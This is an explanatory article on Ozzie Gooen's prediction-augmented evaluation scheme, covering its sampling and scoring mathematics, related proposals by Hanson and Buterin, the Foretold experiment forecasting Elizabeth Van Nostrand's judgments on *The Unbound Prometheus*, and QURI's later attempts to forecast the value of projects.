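# Prediction-augmented evaluation: Ozzie Gooen's scheme for scaling costly judgments

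## The 2018 proposal and how it works

Prediction-augmented evaluation is a method for assessing more things than a trusted evaluator has time to study. The evaluator examines a few items carefully, other people forecast what the evaluator would conclude about every item, and readers rely on the forecasts for the items the evaluator hasn't judged. Research papers, grant proposals and online comments arrive by the thousand, but few people can assess them well, and a good assessment of even one may take days. An organization that hires more evaluators to keep up will often get weaker ones, or ones who score by different standards.

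Ozzie Gooen named the method and described its parts in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018). A *judge* is a trusted person, group or procedure that studies an item fully and then gives a verdict, called the *judgment*. A *forecaster* (Gooen wrote "predictor") is a person or program that predicts the judgment before the judge makes it. The *aggregate* combines everyone's predictions for an item, for example by averaging them, and is the number a reader would look up.

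Forecasters in this design predict what a particular judge will conclude, so they predict the truth only indirectly. For Gooen, even "US GDP" means US GDP according to some named process. The choice of judge therefore mattered a good deal to him. He preferred organizations to individuals because he thought individuals often fail to deliver evaluations they promised years earlier. A legal trust could perhaps ensure that the organization makes its judgments. The most useful judge would be one that several groups with quite different opinions all trust.

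### Samantha and the hundred papers

Gooen explained the mechanics with an invented reviewer, Samantha, who scores research papers from 1 to 10. She is thorough and people trust her scores, but there are far too many papers for her to review them all. So a group of forecasters gets a month to predict her scores for 100 papers. Each forecaster gives a probability distribution, say 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, which is more informative than a single score of 7. At the end of the month, Samantha reviews 10 of the papers, chosen at random. Each paper therefore has a 10% chance of being fully judged, which is called its *sampling probability*.

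A reviewer might normally spend 4 hours on a paper, so reviewing 100 papers would take 400 hours. In the same time, a judge could review 10 papers for 40 hours each. Gooen saw this as a main attraction of the scheme, because with forecasters covering the large number of papers, the judge can evaluate a few far more rigorously than would otherwise be practical. However, 40 hours of study may turn up flaws that no forecaster could have anticipated, so better judgments can also be harder to predict.

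The draw must be random, and the forecasters must not know its result in advance, so that they have a reason to work on every paper. Suppose a sponsor is willing to pay a forecaster $2 per paper for a good forecast. The sponsor can check only the 10 papers that Samantha judges, so it pays $20 for a good forecast on each of those and nothing on the other 90. Before the draw, a good forecast on any paper is worth 10% of $20, or $2. In general, the sponsor divides the intended payment by the sampling probability. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, proposes sharing out grants among software projects on the Ethereum blockchain by forecasting a jury's verdicts. It compares the forecasters to students who must revise every topic because any of them might come up in the exam.

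The same ten papers also measure how good the forecasts are. Say the aggregate misses Samantha's score by an amount that varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average miss on ten random papers then estimates the average miss on all hundred with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.3 \text{ points.}$$

If the aggregate forecast averages 0.9 points too high on the judged papers, a reader can reasonably subtract about 0.9 from the forecasts for the other ninety. The checks don't show whether the forecast for any single unjudged paper is accurate, and errors of a point or more are still common. Repeating the process makes the averages more precise, with ten batches reducing the standard error to about 0.1. Repeated batches also let outsiders see which forecasters deserve more weight in the aggregate, which is why Gooen imagined running the process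 many times.

The precision of that average depends almost entirely on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of papers. Samantha could judge 10 papers out of 10,000 in the same 400 hours and still estimate the average miss to within about 0.3 points. At $50 an hour, her time costs $20,000 however long the list is, but the cost of forecasting grows with the list. Five forecasters, each paid $2 a paper, cost $1,000 for a hundred papers and $100,000 for ten thousand. That is still far below the $2 million that 4-hour reviews of every paper would cost, but most of the money now goes to forecasting, and $2 is not much for reading a paper. Payments also become rarer and larger. With a sampling probability of 0.1%, the sponsor has to offer $2,000 on each judged paper to keep the expected payment at $2, and most forecasters who cover only a few dozen papers will earn nothing. Even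 in the original batch of 100, someone who forecasts just five papers has a 58% chance that none of them is judged.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Gooen left the payment formula open. He called incentives "a bit tricky to work out" and suggested paying for some mixture of accuracy and quantity, with screening at sign-up to keep out bots. A formula that seems reasonable can still reward exaggeration.

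Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that Samantha will give this paper more than 7, and the sponsor pays in proportion to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Reporting 70% earns, on average, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reporting 100% earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, so a forecaster who wants to earn the most will claim to be certain.

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The *log score* is one: the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, with 0 as the best possible result on a yes-or-no question. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports *q* expects

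$$E(q) = 0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this curve is 0.7/*q* − 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the curve peaks. Honestly reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for reporting 50% and −0.76 for reporting 90%. A forecaster who gives zero probability to the actual outcome scores minus infinity, so in practice a sponsor would add a fixed sum to every score and cap the loss. The same rule works for judgments on a scale from 1 to 10, where the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the number Samantha chose.

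Random sampling does not change any of this. Multiplying the payment by ten but making it only one time in ten leaves the peak of the curve in the same place, as long as the draw does not depend on the forecasts.

### Scaling and amplification

Gooen distinguished two benefits, *scaling* and *amplification*. Scaling means that the forecasters cover many more items than the judge could, and do it sooner. Amplification means that the forecasters' work makes the judge faster or better. For example, a forecaster who has learned which arguments and data Samantha cares about might write her a summary, and she might come to trust the people who understand her system best.

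Gooen expected scaling to matter much more than amplification, especially in early use. The design supports this expectation, because scaling only requires the judge to keep judging. The forecasting and judging layers are therefore nearly independent, and operators can test and improve each separately, whereas amplification removes this independence.

Scaling reproduces the judge's biases along with the judge's skill. Yeung and colleagues let *w* be the true value of an item and *b* the jurors' average bias. A trader who knows both will forecast *w* + *b*, since that is what the jury will say on average, but a trader who has no idea of the bias can do no better than *w*. They therefore suggest hiding the jurors' identities during trading. Samantha's forecasters, by contrast, improve by studying her past scores, so if she is too hard on short papers, they will learn to repeat that error across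 a hundred papers. They can't predict random variation in her scores, such as the effect of a bad mood on a particular day, so a good aggregate of their forecasts may well be more consistent than she is.

The two benefits resemble the steps of iterated distillation and amplification, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's plan for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to evaluate directly. A person breaks a hard task into simpler ones with the help of AI assistants (amplification), a new model learns to imitate the result (distillation), and the cycle repeats. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) summarize the plan. Gooen acknowledged that Christiano had already written about very similar ideas. Gooen's version needs no machine learning, though he expected programs to join the forecasters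 eventually.

Gooen later decided that "distillation" was the wrong word for what forecasters do, because it implies that the learned skill is compact and costs almost nothing to use. He replaced it with *instillation*, in which a team learns how a judge evaluates, and *proliferation*, in which the team applies that skill to, say, 10,000 films. The distinction is useful because a team can succeed at one and fail at the other, for example by predicting a judge very well but charging too much per film. He guessed that the new words would not catch on.

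### Letting the judge choose

With random sampling, the judge spends most of their hours on items that the forecasters probably got right. Gooen described a variant he thought might be more efficient, *selective evaluation*, in which the judge reads the forecasts first and challenges the most questionable ones. There is some evidence for this from content moderation. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that uses machine learning to predict which cases moderators would disagree about and sends those to a panel. In simulations, it did better than assigning cases to panels at random.

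*Venire* is meant to improve decisions on the cases the panel sees, but Gooen's judge also has to keep forecasters working on the cases nobody sees. Gooen worried that forecasters would concentrate on the items they expected the judge to pick. An error that all the forecasters share would be worse, because the item wouldn't look questionable and the judge would never check it. The items the judge did check would then be little guide to the rest. A film experiment by the blockchain arbitration company Kleros, *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, illustrates a mixed rule for choosing what to judge. Traders predict how the company's co-founder Clément Lesaege will rate 16 films, and he watches five: the three with the highest predicted ratings, one of his choice, and one at random. The top three are sensible films for him to watch but a poor test of the traders, since films with the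 highest estimates are disproportionately ones the market has overestimated. Only the random film gives a fair check, and one film is very little evidence of the traders' accuracy.

Gooen's other variant keeps the lottery but gives a higher chance of judgment to items where a better forecast would be worth more. Suppose an important paper has a 50% chance and a minor one 5%, and the sponsor pays a flat $20 for a good forecast on any judged paper. A good forecast is then worth $10 on average for the important paper and $1 for the minor one, so forecasters put more effort into important papers without being told to. Because the judged papers over-represent the important ones, each error must be weighted by the inverse of the paper's chance of judgment when measuring accuracy, so an error on the minor paper counts ten times as much as one on the important paper. This seems the better of the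 two variants, because every item has some chance of judgment, which could still expose an error that forecasters share.

### Forecasts or markets

The forecasts could come from a prediction market, where traders would buy and sell contracts that pay according to Samantha's score, and the price would serve as the aggregate forecast. Gooen accepted that this would work in theory but doubted that it would scale. He had not seen anyone subsidize markets well for even a few dozen useful questions, and his systems would need thousands. Trading also takes more effort per question than stating a probability. He preferred forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where participants enter a distribution over a continuous quantity and build up a track record.

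Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2018), in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, arrived at almost the same design, but using markets. Users bet on whether a moderator, "Doug", would approve a post. Doug rules on perhaps fewer than 0.01% of posts, which the system picks at random, either uniformly or with probability proportional to the money at stake. It refunds bets on the rest. Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, had already tried to merge an earlier proposal of Buterin's with one of Christiano's that used machine learning to predict a moderator's decisions.

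Replies to Buterin's post pointed out a weakness in betting that favors Gooen's approach. When a post is obviously spam, nobody bets in its favor, so there is nothing to win by betting against it. Buterin answered that spammers would bet on their own posts, and the people who bet against them would win that money. That may be enough for spam, but most forecasters might agree about Samantha's papers. A sponsor who pays by log score rewards a correct forecast whether or not anyone disagrees. Markets do have one clear advantage over a simple average, because a manipulator's money goes to whoever corrects the price, while an average includes the false forecast uncorrected.

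According to Blockworks, Buterin now expects AI traders to make it practical to run millions of small markets on questions too minor to attract human traders. That would remove much of the overhead Gooen objected to in 2018, though someone would still have to fund the markets.

### When forecasts affect the outcome

A commenter on Gooen's post raised a problem from decision markets, where a bet pays out only if the decision-maker picks the option in question. Suppose a funder supports any project whose forecast benefit is at least 64. One project's current forecast is 50, but a forecaster knows the true figure is 60. Forecasters are paid according to how much closer they move the forecast to the truth, but only for funded projects. An honest forecast of 60 would earn nothing because the project would stay unfunded. The forecaster can instead move the forecast to 64, which gets the project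 funded even though its true benefit is below the threshold, and be paid for 6 points of improvement, since the error falls from 10 to 4.

The commenter then considered two repairs. Paying for participation avoids the problem but encourages too many people to forecast questions with obvious answers. Paying each forecaster for the improvement over the previous forecast removes that incentive, but seemed likely to bring back the original problem. Gooen replied that there were many possible approaches and that experiments would be more informative than theory. He sketched two ideas. One was to have forecasters also predict how valuable particular forecasts and forecasters are, and to pay accordingly. The other was to combine precise judgments of things that happen with rougher judgments of things that never will. Like the commenter, he suspected that a simple decision market with one or two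 such fixes would not be robust.

This objection doesn't apply to Samantha's case. Her papers exist whatever the forecasters say, and the draw ignores the forecasts, so exaggerating can't get a paper judged. The objection does apply when the items are proposals and the judgment needs results, since an unfunded project produces none. Several of the uses Gooen listed avoid this problem. A scientist could list 100 yes-or-no questions and promise to answer a random subset in ten years; lower courts could predict what higher courts would rule, with the higher courts rehearing some cases; new forum moderators could predict a trusted moderator's decisions. He also suggested human checks on the decisions an AI system recommends, and moral questions such as those raised by self-driving cars, if people could agree on a process for judging them. Estimating the impact of projects, one of the uses that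 interested him most, avoids the problem only if the projects have already happened.

Amplification also gives forecasters a way to influence the judge, and Gooen warned that their summaries could bias Samantha. Forecasters gain if her score matches their forecast, so a persuasive one can profit by moving her judgment toward the forecast instead of moving the forecast toward her judgment. The forecast would then pass the accuracy checks. Gooen advised only that such feedback be handled with care. Samantha could protect the measurement by recording one score before she reads anything from the forecasters and another afterwards, since the gap would show how far they had moved her. Judges can also cheat. Buterin noted that Doug could bet on rulings he is about to make, and wanted a transparent group in his place.

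### Hanson's thirty-year version

A day after Gooen's post, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) published a plan with the same core idea but a much slower evaluation, in *How To Fund Prestige Science*. Hanson observes that students, journalists and funders want to associate with prestigious scientists, and that today's rankings of prestige are crude and political. He proposes that speculative markets estimate how careful historians will eventually rank each paper. Every paper has a small chance of being selected for evaluation in about 30 years. If a paper is selected, several independent groups of historians study its influence, the soundness of its arguments and the influence it would have had with more attention, then rank it against papers of its own time. The median rank becomes official and determines what the contracts pay. Traders who do not want to wait three decades can sell their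 contracts earlier.

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed betting markets on scientific questions, with an "audit lottery" for markets whose stakes are too small to pay for a verdict. Suppose a market holds $10, judging may consume at most 10% of the stakes, and a judge charges $5. Only $1 is available for the fee, so the whole $10 is gambled on a one-in-five chance at $50. If the gamble wins, 10% of the stakes covers the fee and every bet is worth five times as much. If it loses, the bets are worthless and no judge is needed. This is the same arithmetic as Samantha's, with a sampling probability of 20%.

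Hanson's 2018 plan also addresses who checks the judge, whereas Gooen mostly relied on reputation and good institutions. In Hanson's scheme, historians have perhaps a one-in-three chance of being re-evaluated by other historians 30 years later, and markets forecast how well their verdicts will hold up. Institutions would use those prices to choose historians now. This gives a market estimate of a judge's reliability, but it makes the wait for results much longer. Samantha's forecasters get feedback at the end of the month, while a forecaster who learns the result after 30 years cannot use it to improve.

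Lack of demand may be a bigger obstacle than delay. Hanson argued in *More Academic Prestige Futures* that patrons fund science mainly to gain prestige by association, so they may not want a better way to fund useful research. In 2018 he suggested a comparatively cheap first step, which was to hire historians to rank randomly chosen scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago and see how much the rankings vary between teams and with the effort spent. Anyone using Gooen's scheme would also need to know whether judges agree with themselves and each other. The scheme's first trial, in 2019, also used historical material, taken from a single book.

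## The test on a history book, 2019–20

Gooen spent much of a year building Foretold.io, a site for experiments of this kind, and opened a beta version in 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, backed it with $90,000. People posted questions on the site, forecast the answers and received scores once someone settled the questions. The site was open source, groups could keep private collections of questions, and programs could enter forecasts alongside people. Unlike on Metaculus, forecasters could see each other's predictions.

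Foretold accepted any probability distribution, while most forecasting sites accepted only a probability for a yes-or-no question or, at best, a simple curve. A user could type "5 to 20" and get a curve over that range, or combine several curves into one with two peaks. This helps when forecasting a judge's conclusions, because careful judges often end up unsure. For example, a researcher might decide after 45 minutes that pre-industrial Britain is about 65% likely to have had a legal climate more favorable to industrialization than continental Europe did, but suspect that ten more hours would move that figure to anywhere between 40% and 85%. Her judgment is then a curve over the percentages from 0 to 100, and a forecaster has to predict the whole curve.

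### Two pilots on Rome

The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher who blogged a series of "epistemic spot checks", in which she investigated a few claims from a book to decide whether to trust the rest. In *Epistemic Spot Check Scaling Experiment* (2019), she told readers that anyone would be able to bet on her rulings. She would check a subset of the claims and resolve the others as "ambiguous". The organizers had money for prizes but none to pay her for her time, so she asked readers for $1,000 to $2,000.

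Two small pilots on books about ancient Rome went badly. In the first, described in *Epistemic Spot Check The Fate of Rome Kyle Harper* (2019), Van Nostrand found the questions hard to write. She had expected to confirm in two minutes that Roman cities had a "very high" disease burden, but could only answer 60% to 90%, because nobody had defined the difference between "high" and "very high". She also misread a claim about population growth and posted a question that nearly reversed it. After the second pilot, she wrote in *Epistemic Spot Checks The Fall of Rome* (2019) that the predictions so far "haven't been very accurate". Forecasters had put only about a tenth as much effort into the pilots as they put into the next round.

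### Ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*

The third round used David Landes's history of the Industrial Revolution, *The Unbound Prometheus*. The organizers published the results that December in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019). They called the round an exploration rather than an experiment because they were trying several ideas at once and made some decisions along the way.

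Van Nostrand picked ten claims from the book and added a question about its overall reliability. She rated each claim from 1 to 10 for importance to the book's thesis, then spent three minutes on a first estimate, which the organizers called her *prior*. Nineteen forecasters, recruited from effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research per claim. They did not know which claims she would judge, and they could explain their reasoning in comments.

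A random number generator picked eight of the ten claims, and Van Nostrand spent six hours evaluating them, an average of 45 minutes each. She spent less time on claims that quickly became obvious. Before she started, the organizers gave her a list of the forecasters' sources and arguments, with probabilities and overall opinions removed. For example, one forecaster had written that the claim about British law was probably true because the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited the monarch's power, and she was shown only the part about the monarch's power. After settling on an answer, she could read the parts that had been removed and revise her answer, but she changed none of the eight.

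She then spent another three hours on each of two randomly chosen claims. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and entered new estimates. The organizers concluded that she was highly consistent, but the check was weak. Van Nostrand explained in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019) that the two chosen claims stood to gain least from more time, since both were narrow factual questions with limited material. Rereading her notes tested whether she turned the same beliefs into the same numbers, but not whether another careful researcher would have agreed with her. She was quite unsure about some of the broader claims herself. In *How's that Epistemic Spot Check Project Coming?*, she wrote that scholars could not even agree on whether British patent protection was strong or weak, and she worried that she had missed data that would settle such questions.

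### Paying forecasters to beat the crowd

Each forecaster received a fixed sum for taking part and a larger bonus proportional to how far their forecast outscored the aggregate. Someone who copied the aggregate would therefore earn no bonus. The advertised prizes went up to $65 a question.

A small change to this rule turns the contest into a prediction market, as one of the organizers explained in the comments on *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the companion report. Let *S*(*p*) be the score for giving probability *p* to what happened, and pay the forecaster in position *t* for improving on the forecast just before theirs:

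$$\text{payment}_t = S(p_t) - S(p_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the forecast for a yes-or-no claim starts at 50%, Ann moves it to 70% and Ben moves it to 90%. With *S*(*p*) = ln *p*, Ann earns ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 if the answer is yes, and Ben earns ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25. If the answer is no, Ann loses 0.51 and Ben loses 1.10. The intermediate forecasts cancel when the payments are added, so if the answer is yes the sponsor owes ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 in total, however many people moved the forecast.

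Ann could have made the same bet by buying shares. Imagine an automated dealer who sells shares in each outcome, each of which pays $1 if that outcome happens. When traders hold *x*ᵢ shares in outcome *i*, they have paid the dealer a total that depends on the cost function *C*, and the price of one more share is the slope of *C*:

$$C(x) = b \ln \sum_j e^{x_j/b}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/b}}.$$

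Taking the logarithm of the price gives *b* ln *p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *C*(*x*). The right-hand side is what the shares pay if outcome *i* happens, minus their cost. A trader's profit is therefore the change their trade causes in *b* ln *p*ᵢ, which is *b* times the payment in the scoring contest. If *b* is $10, Ann moves the price from 50% to 70% by buying about 8.47 "yes" shares for $5.11. She makes $3.36 if the answer is yes and loses $5.11 if it is no, ten times her contest payments.

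A commenter pointed out that, unlike traders in a market, the forecasters had no money at risk. When forecasters can't lose money, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty. Suppose the aggregate puts the probability of a yes at 70%, and a forecaster agrees. Reporting 70% earns no bonus, but reporting 99% earns ln(0.99/0.7) = 0.35 if the answer is yes and, with losses cut off at zero, nothing if it is no, for an average gain of 0.24. Gooen answered that the organizers knew and trusted the participants, the scoring rule capped the winnings, and most of the money had gone to people with thoughtful forecasts. He agreed that a site open to everyone would need more protection, perhaps by paying newcomers only after they had built up a record.

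Paying people to beat the aggregate also discourages them from helping each other, since a useful comment improves everyone else's forecasts. Several participants still wrote detailed comments, possibly because they knew Van Nostrand would read them. After seeing the results, the organizers doubled the payments because the original rule had been too harsh. This came too late to affect the existing forecasts, but it suggests that the original payments might not have kept people coming back.

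### How accurate the forecasts were

The aggregate was a simple average of everyone's final forecasts. It had an average log score of about −0.5, while Van Nostrand's three-minute priors scored about −4. The organizers compared these scores to giving 70% and about 5%, respectively, to something that then happened. Those comparisons fit logarithms in base 2, where each point lost halves the probability:

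$$2^{-0.5} \approx 0.71, \qquad 2^{-4} \approx 0.06.$$

The same scores would correspond to 61% and 2% with natural logarithms, which the organizer used in the comment on markets. Either way, the comparison to a yes-or-no question is loose, because the forecasters were predicting curves.

One common way to score a curve *f* against a judge's curve *j* is to average the log score over the judge's curve, and then subtract what the judge's own curve would have scored:

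$$S = \int j(x)\,\log_2 \frac{f(x)}{j(x)}\,dx.$$

A perfect match scores 0. Rules like this penalize overconfidence severely. Suppose the judge's curve is centered on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a forecaster's curve is centered on 70%. The forecaster scores about −12.7 with a standard deviation of 5 points and about −1.5 with a standard deviation of 15, even though the forecaster's best guess is equally wrong in both cases.

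If Foretold's rule behaved like this one, −4 is very easy to beat. A flat forecast, which treats every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely, would score as badly as −4 only if the judge's answer covered just six or so points of the scale. Van Nostrand's ranges in the pilots were often much wider, such as 60% to 90%. Her priors probably did badly because they were too narrow, and a forecaster could have done much better by being less certain. The organizers similarly noticed that mixing the forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them. A score of −0.5 is still good, but the gap between it and −4 overstates how much the forecasters knew about the Industrial Revolution or about Van Nostrand.

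Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question. The organizers offered three possible reasons. On most questions, the first forecaster was one of the best in the group; averaging two or three curves may have added most of the missing uncertainty; and later forecasters could see the aggregate and may have stayed close to it. Whatever the reason, a sponsor might get much of the benefit from two or three good forecasters per claim.

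The organizers also recruited paid workers from Positly, an online platform, to see how people without forecasting experience would do. The workers earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the top three, and their aggregate scored about −4, not meaningfully better than the priors. The organizers added this group after the main round had finished and did not tell the workers that Van Nostrand was the judge. The workers also put in less effort and never used curves with several peaks. The comparison therefore can't show whether the first group did better because of skill, effort or familiarity with Van Nostrand. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups also overlapped for roughly 80–90% of the run, and with only eight judged claims, one or two unusual questions could shift either average considerably.

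### What the forecasts cost

To compare costs, the organizers surveyed the participants and estimated the value of their time. Getting an aggregate forecast for a claim from the 19 forecasters cost about 120% of what it cost to have Van Nostrand judge it. They then estimated the benefit by treating the mean of her final curve as the true answer and asking how much of the improvement from her prior to her judgment the forecasters had achieved:

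$$\text{value ratio} = \frac{S(\text{aggregate}) - S(\text{prior})}{S(\text{judgment}) - S(\text{prior})}.$$

The experimenters weighted each claim by its importance. The two reports give the forecasters a benefit-cost ratio of 72% or 73% relative to Van Nostrand, which implies a value ratio of about 0.725 × 1.20 = 87%. If $100 spent on Van Nostrand buys 100 units of information about a claim, the forecasters provide 87 units for $120. The crowdworkers' ratio was negative because their averages gave the answer treated as true a lower probability than Van Nostrand's priors had.

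The 87% figure is rather generous to the method. It starts from the same poor priors, so a wide, uninformative forecast might have produced a good part of the gain. It also assumes that Van Nostrand's average answer was correct. A commenter noted that the figure could also understate the forecasters' performance, because they were trying to match her whole curve but the calculation counts only the probability they put near its mean. The cost estimate leaves out the organizers' own time, although writing clear questions had been one of the main difficulties in the pilots.

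Even on these figures, anyone who wanted these ten claims evaluated should simply have asked Van Nostrand. The organizers were testing whether forecasters could predict her work at all, and had made no serious attempt to reduce costs. Gooen also noted that her time was fairly cheap compared with that of judges he might want later. If a judge cost twice as much and the forecasters did equally well, the cost ratio would fall to 60% and the benefit-cost ratio would rise to about 1.45, though such a judge might well be harder to predict.

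The stronger argument for the method is that it scales, but the experiment barely tested this. Van Nostrand judged eight of the ten claims, so the forecasts extended her work to only two more. With 100 claims and the same eight judgments, each claim would have had an 8% chance of being judged instead of 80%, and the payment for each judged claim would have been ten times as large. The experiment didn't show whether 19 people would research 100 claims carefully on those terms.

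### Objections and replies

One commenter asked why a researcher with 100 questions shouldn't just hire ten people to investigate ten questions each and pay them according to the quality of their work. Evaluating research is usually much easier than doing it. An employer can also reward a clear explanation, or an employee who points out the employer's bias, whereas a forecaster earns money only by agreeing with the judge. The commenter thought forecasting would suit a fairly narrow range of questions, because forecasters have no advantage over each other when the relevant information is easy to find, and they earn nothing for knowing information too obscure for the judge to find.

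Gooen agreed that the questions had to fall within such a range and that hiring was more flexible. He expected forecasting to benefit from a visible aggregate, competition and detailed statistics on each person's accuracy, but thought it would be relatively expensive in the short term. Another commenter said that a growing staff needs managers and performance reviews, while a forecasting system might grow without them. Hiring looks better for a job of this size, because the forecasters spent an average of about 30 minutes on a claim, according to the survey, not much less than Van Nostrand's 45. Forecasting would have to become much cheaper per claim before the savings on management mattered.

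A commenter worried that the forecasters and the judge might share biases, since both came from circles around effective altruism and the rationality community, a loose group interested in improving human reasoning. If people in these circles tend to reject conventional wisdom on the same topics, the forecasters would predict Van Nostrand well even where she was wrong. This could also explain part of their lead over the crowdworkers. The commenter thought the effect was probably small. Gooen replied that he did not claim the method got much closer to the truth, only that it could help people deliberate. The organizers suggested asking forecasters for their own opinions as well as their predictions, since someone who predicts the judge accurately and still disagrees may know something she doesn't. The experiment can't show how large the shared bias was, because it had no independent measure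 of the truth.

The organizers worried that the forecasters' comments had influenced the judge. Van Nostrand's refusal to revise her answers shows that the forecasters' opinions didn't sway her at the end, but by then she had already used their sources. If the forecasters found five documents supporting a claim and none against it, their forecasts and her judgment would both move upward, and the forecasts would look more accurate than they were. The organizers proposed repeating the test on questions with known answers, without showing the judge any comments. The forecasters' research did save the judge some time, by her guess between nothing and an hour per question, though she kept no proper record. An organization could keep that benefit and still check for influence by having the judge work alone on a few claims and comparing the forecasters' accuracy on those with their accuracy on the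 rest.

The most important questions may also be the hardest to outsource. The organizers imagined a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which startups the firm will fund. The crowd says "no" every time and is right in 99 cases out of 100, but the one company it misses is worth more than all its correct answers. In the experiment, the claims that Van Nostrand rated as important were no harder to predict than the others. This is mildly reassuring, but all the claims came from one book, and she had chosen them partly because they could serve as forecasting questions. The organizers suggested using forecasts as a first filter and leaving the difficult questions to senior researchers. That would not have helped the venture capitalist, because the crowd was confident about the company it missed.

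Van Nostrand had started on James Scott's *Against the Grain* for the next round and thought its specific claims would be much easier to check than Landes's. She held off researching them to avoid spoiling the questions for forecasters, but the round was on hold while the organizers reworked the project.

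## QURI's attempts to value research, projects and charities

Van Nostrand judged historical claims, most of which have an answer a careful researcher could find. Gooen also wanted forecasts of how much good a project or piece of research does, but there was no judge people already trusted on that question. He worked on this at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit he started in 2019. According to a timeline by QURI, he left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 to work at QURI full-time. By June 2022, QURI had raised over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page.

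Nuño Sempere, a former contractor on Foretold who later worked at QURI, did most of the studies. His series *Estimating value* has more than twenty posts, which together address whether anyone's judgment of value is stable enough to be worth forecasting.

### Forecasting upvotes

Sempere (2020) began with a measure that anyone could check, the number of upvotes a project received. In *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects*, he listed 75 small projects he might do himself and cut the list to 20. Ten forecasters then made 135 predictions on Foretold about how many upvotes the projects would get within a month on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, or on the related site LessWrong. Sempere carried out eight of the projects but published only five, so only five forecasts could be scored.

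| Subject of the project | Median forecast | Middle 50% of forecast | Actual upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, a way of dividing credit | 51 | 33–74 | 31 |
| How long past technology projects took | 46 | 28–68 | 49 |
| Accountability in international supply chains | 34 | 15–57 | 22 |
| Literature that influenced the world | 30 | 17–60 | 20 |
| Two books on making surveys | 35 | 19–59 | 27 |

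The forecasters got the order almost right, swapping only the top two. That is a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Random guessing would do as well about 4% of the time. But the technology project led to two posts, with 20 and 49 upvotes, and Sempere chose afterwards to count the one with 49. Had he counted the other, the correlation would have been a little under 0.6.

The forecasts were also too high. Their means averaged 46 upvotes, while the projects averaged 30. This was partly because of the starting forecast, or prior, which Sempere built by averaging the forecasts of five invented characters. One of them extrapolated from the upvotes on his earlier posts, which he had written up because he expected them to be unusually valuable. The characters' forecasts also counted toward the aggregate, so the human forecasters had trouble moving it. A character called the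 Bent Cynic, which Sempere associated with being depressed, scored better than all the other characters and the human forecasters. He suspected that the cynic saw through polite fictions, which may be true, but almost any pessimist would have done well on these five projects.

The payment rule was an improvement on the one in the history-book test, which had discouraged helpful comments. Write *S* for a forecast's score, *p*₀ for the prior, *p*ᵢ for one person's forecast and *p*₋ᵢ for the combined forecast of everyone else. Sempere's rule was

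$$\text{payment}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(p_i) - S(p_0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(p_{-i}) - S(p_0)\right].$$

The second half rewards people for helping the others, but someone who just copies the prior still collects half of whatever the others add. Sempere paid out $259 in all, about $100 of it in separate prizes for comments. One forecaster got nothing because Sempere had not carried out any of the projects that person had forecast.

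Another participant entered high forecasts for the projects they wanted to see done. This could have affected which projects were chosen, since Sempere had planned to carry out the two with the highest forecasts, along with two random ones and two of his own choice. The commenter on Gooen's 2018 post had described this problem with decision markets.

Upvotes were a weak measure of value. Sempere rated 25 randomly selected forum posts from 1 to 10 for value and found that upvotes accounted for about 27% of the variation in his ratings, a correlation of 0.52. If forecasts correlated with upvotes at 0.9 and the errors at the two steps were unrelated, the forecasts would correlate with his ratings at only 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.47. Nearly all of the loss would come from the choice of upvotes. The supply-chain post shows how upvotes and value can differ. Sempere published it on April Fools' Day among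 a batch of joke proposals, and readers didn't take it very seriously, though he still thought the cause could use millions of dollars a year. He concluded that forecasters should have predicted rubric scores from more than one judge.

### One evaluator's estimates

Sempere also tried making the judgments himself. He scored all of Gooen's posts in "quality-adjusted research papers", a unit he made up. A good blog post was worth about a thousandth of a unit, a fairly valuable paper a tenth, and Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory more than a thousand. He valued Guesstimate, a tool Gooen built in 2016 for calculating with uncertain numbers, at 10 to 100 units, more than all of Gooen's other work combined. Foretold had the second-highest score.

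Sempere estimated Guesstimate's value by guessing the average value of the roughly 17,000 models people had built with it. His total of 10 to 100 units implies that the average model is worth 0.0006 to 0.006 units, about as much as a good blog post. A reader who thinks most of the models were idle experiments would get a much lower total. Sempere also had a rubric, but he tried different formulas for combining its items until the results matched his intuitions, so it could do little to correct them. Gooen said he would have paid around $1,000 for the review, and at least $10,000 if he could be sure it was "fairly correct". He said the result, if true, would push him back toward building software.

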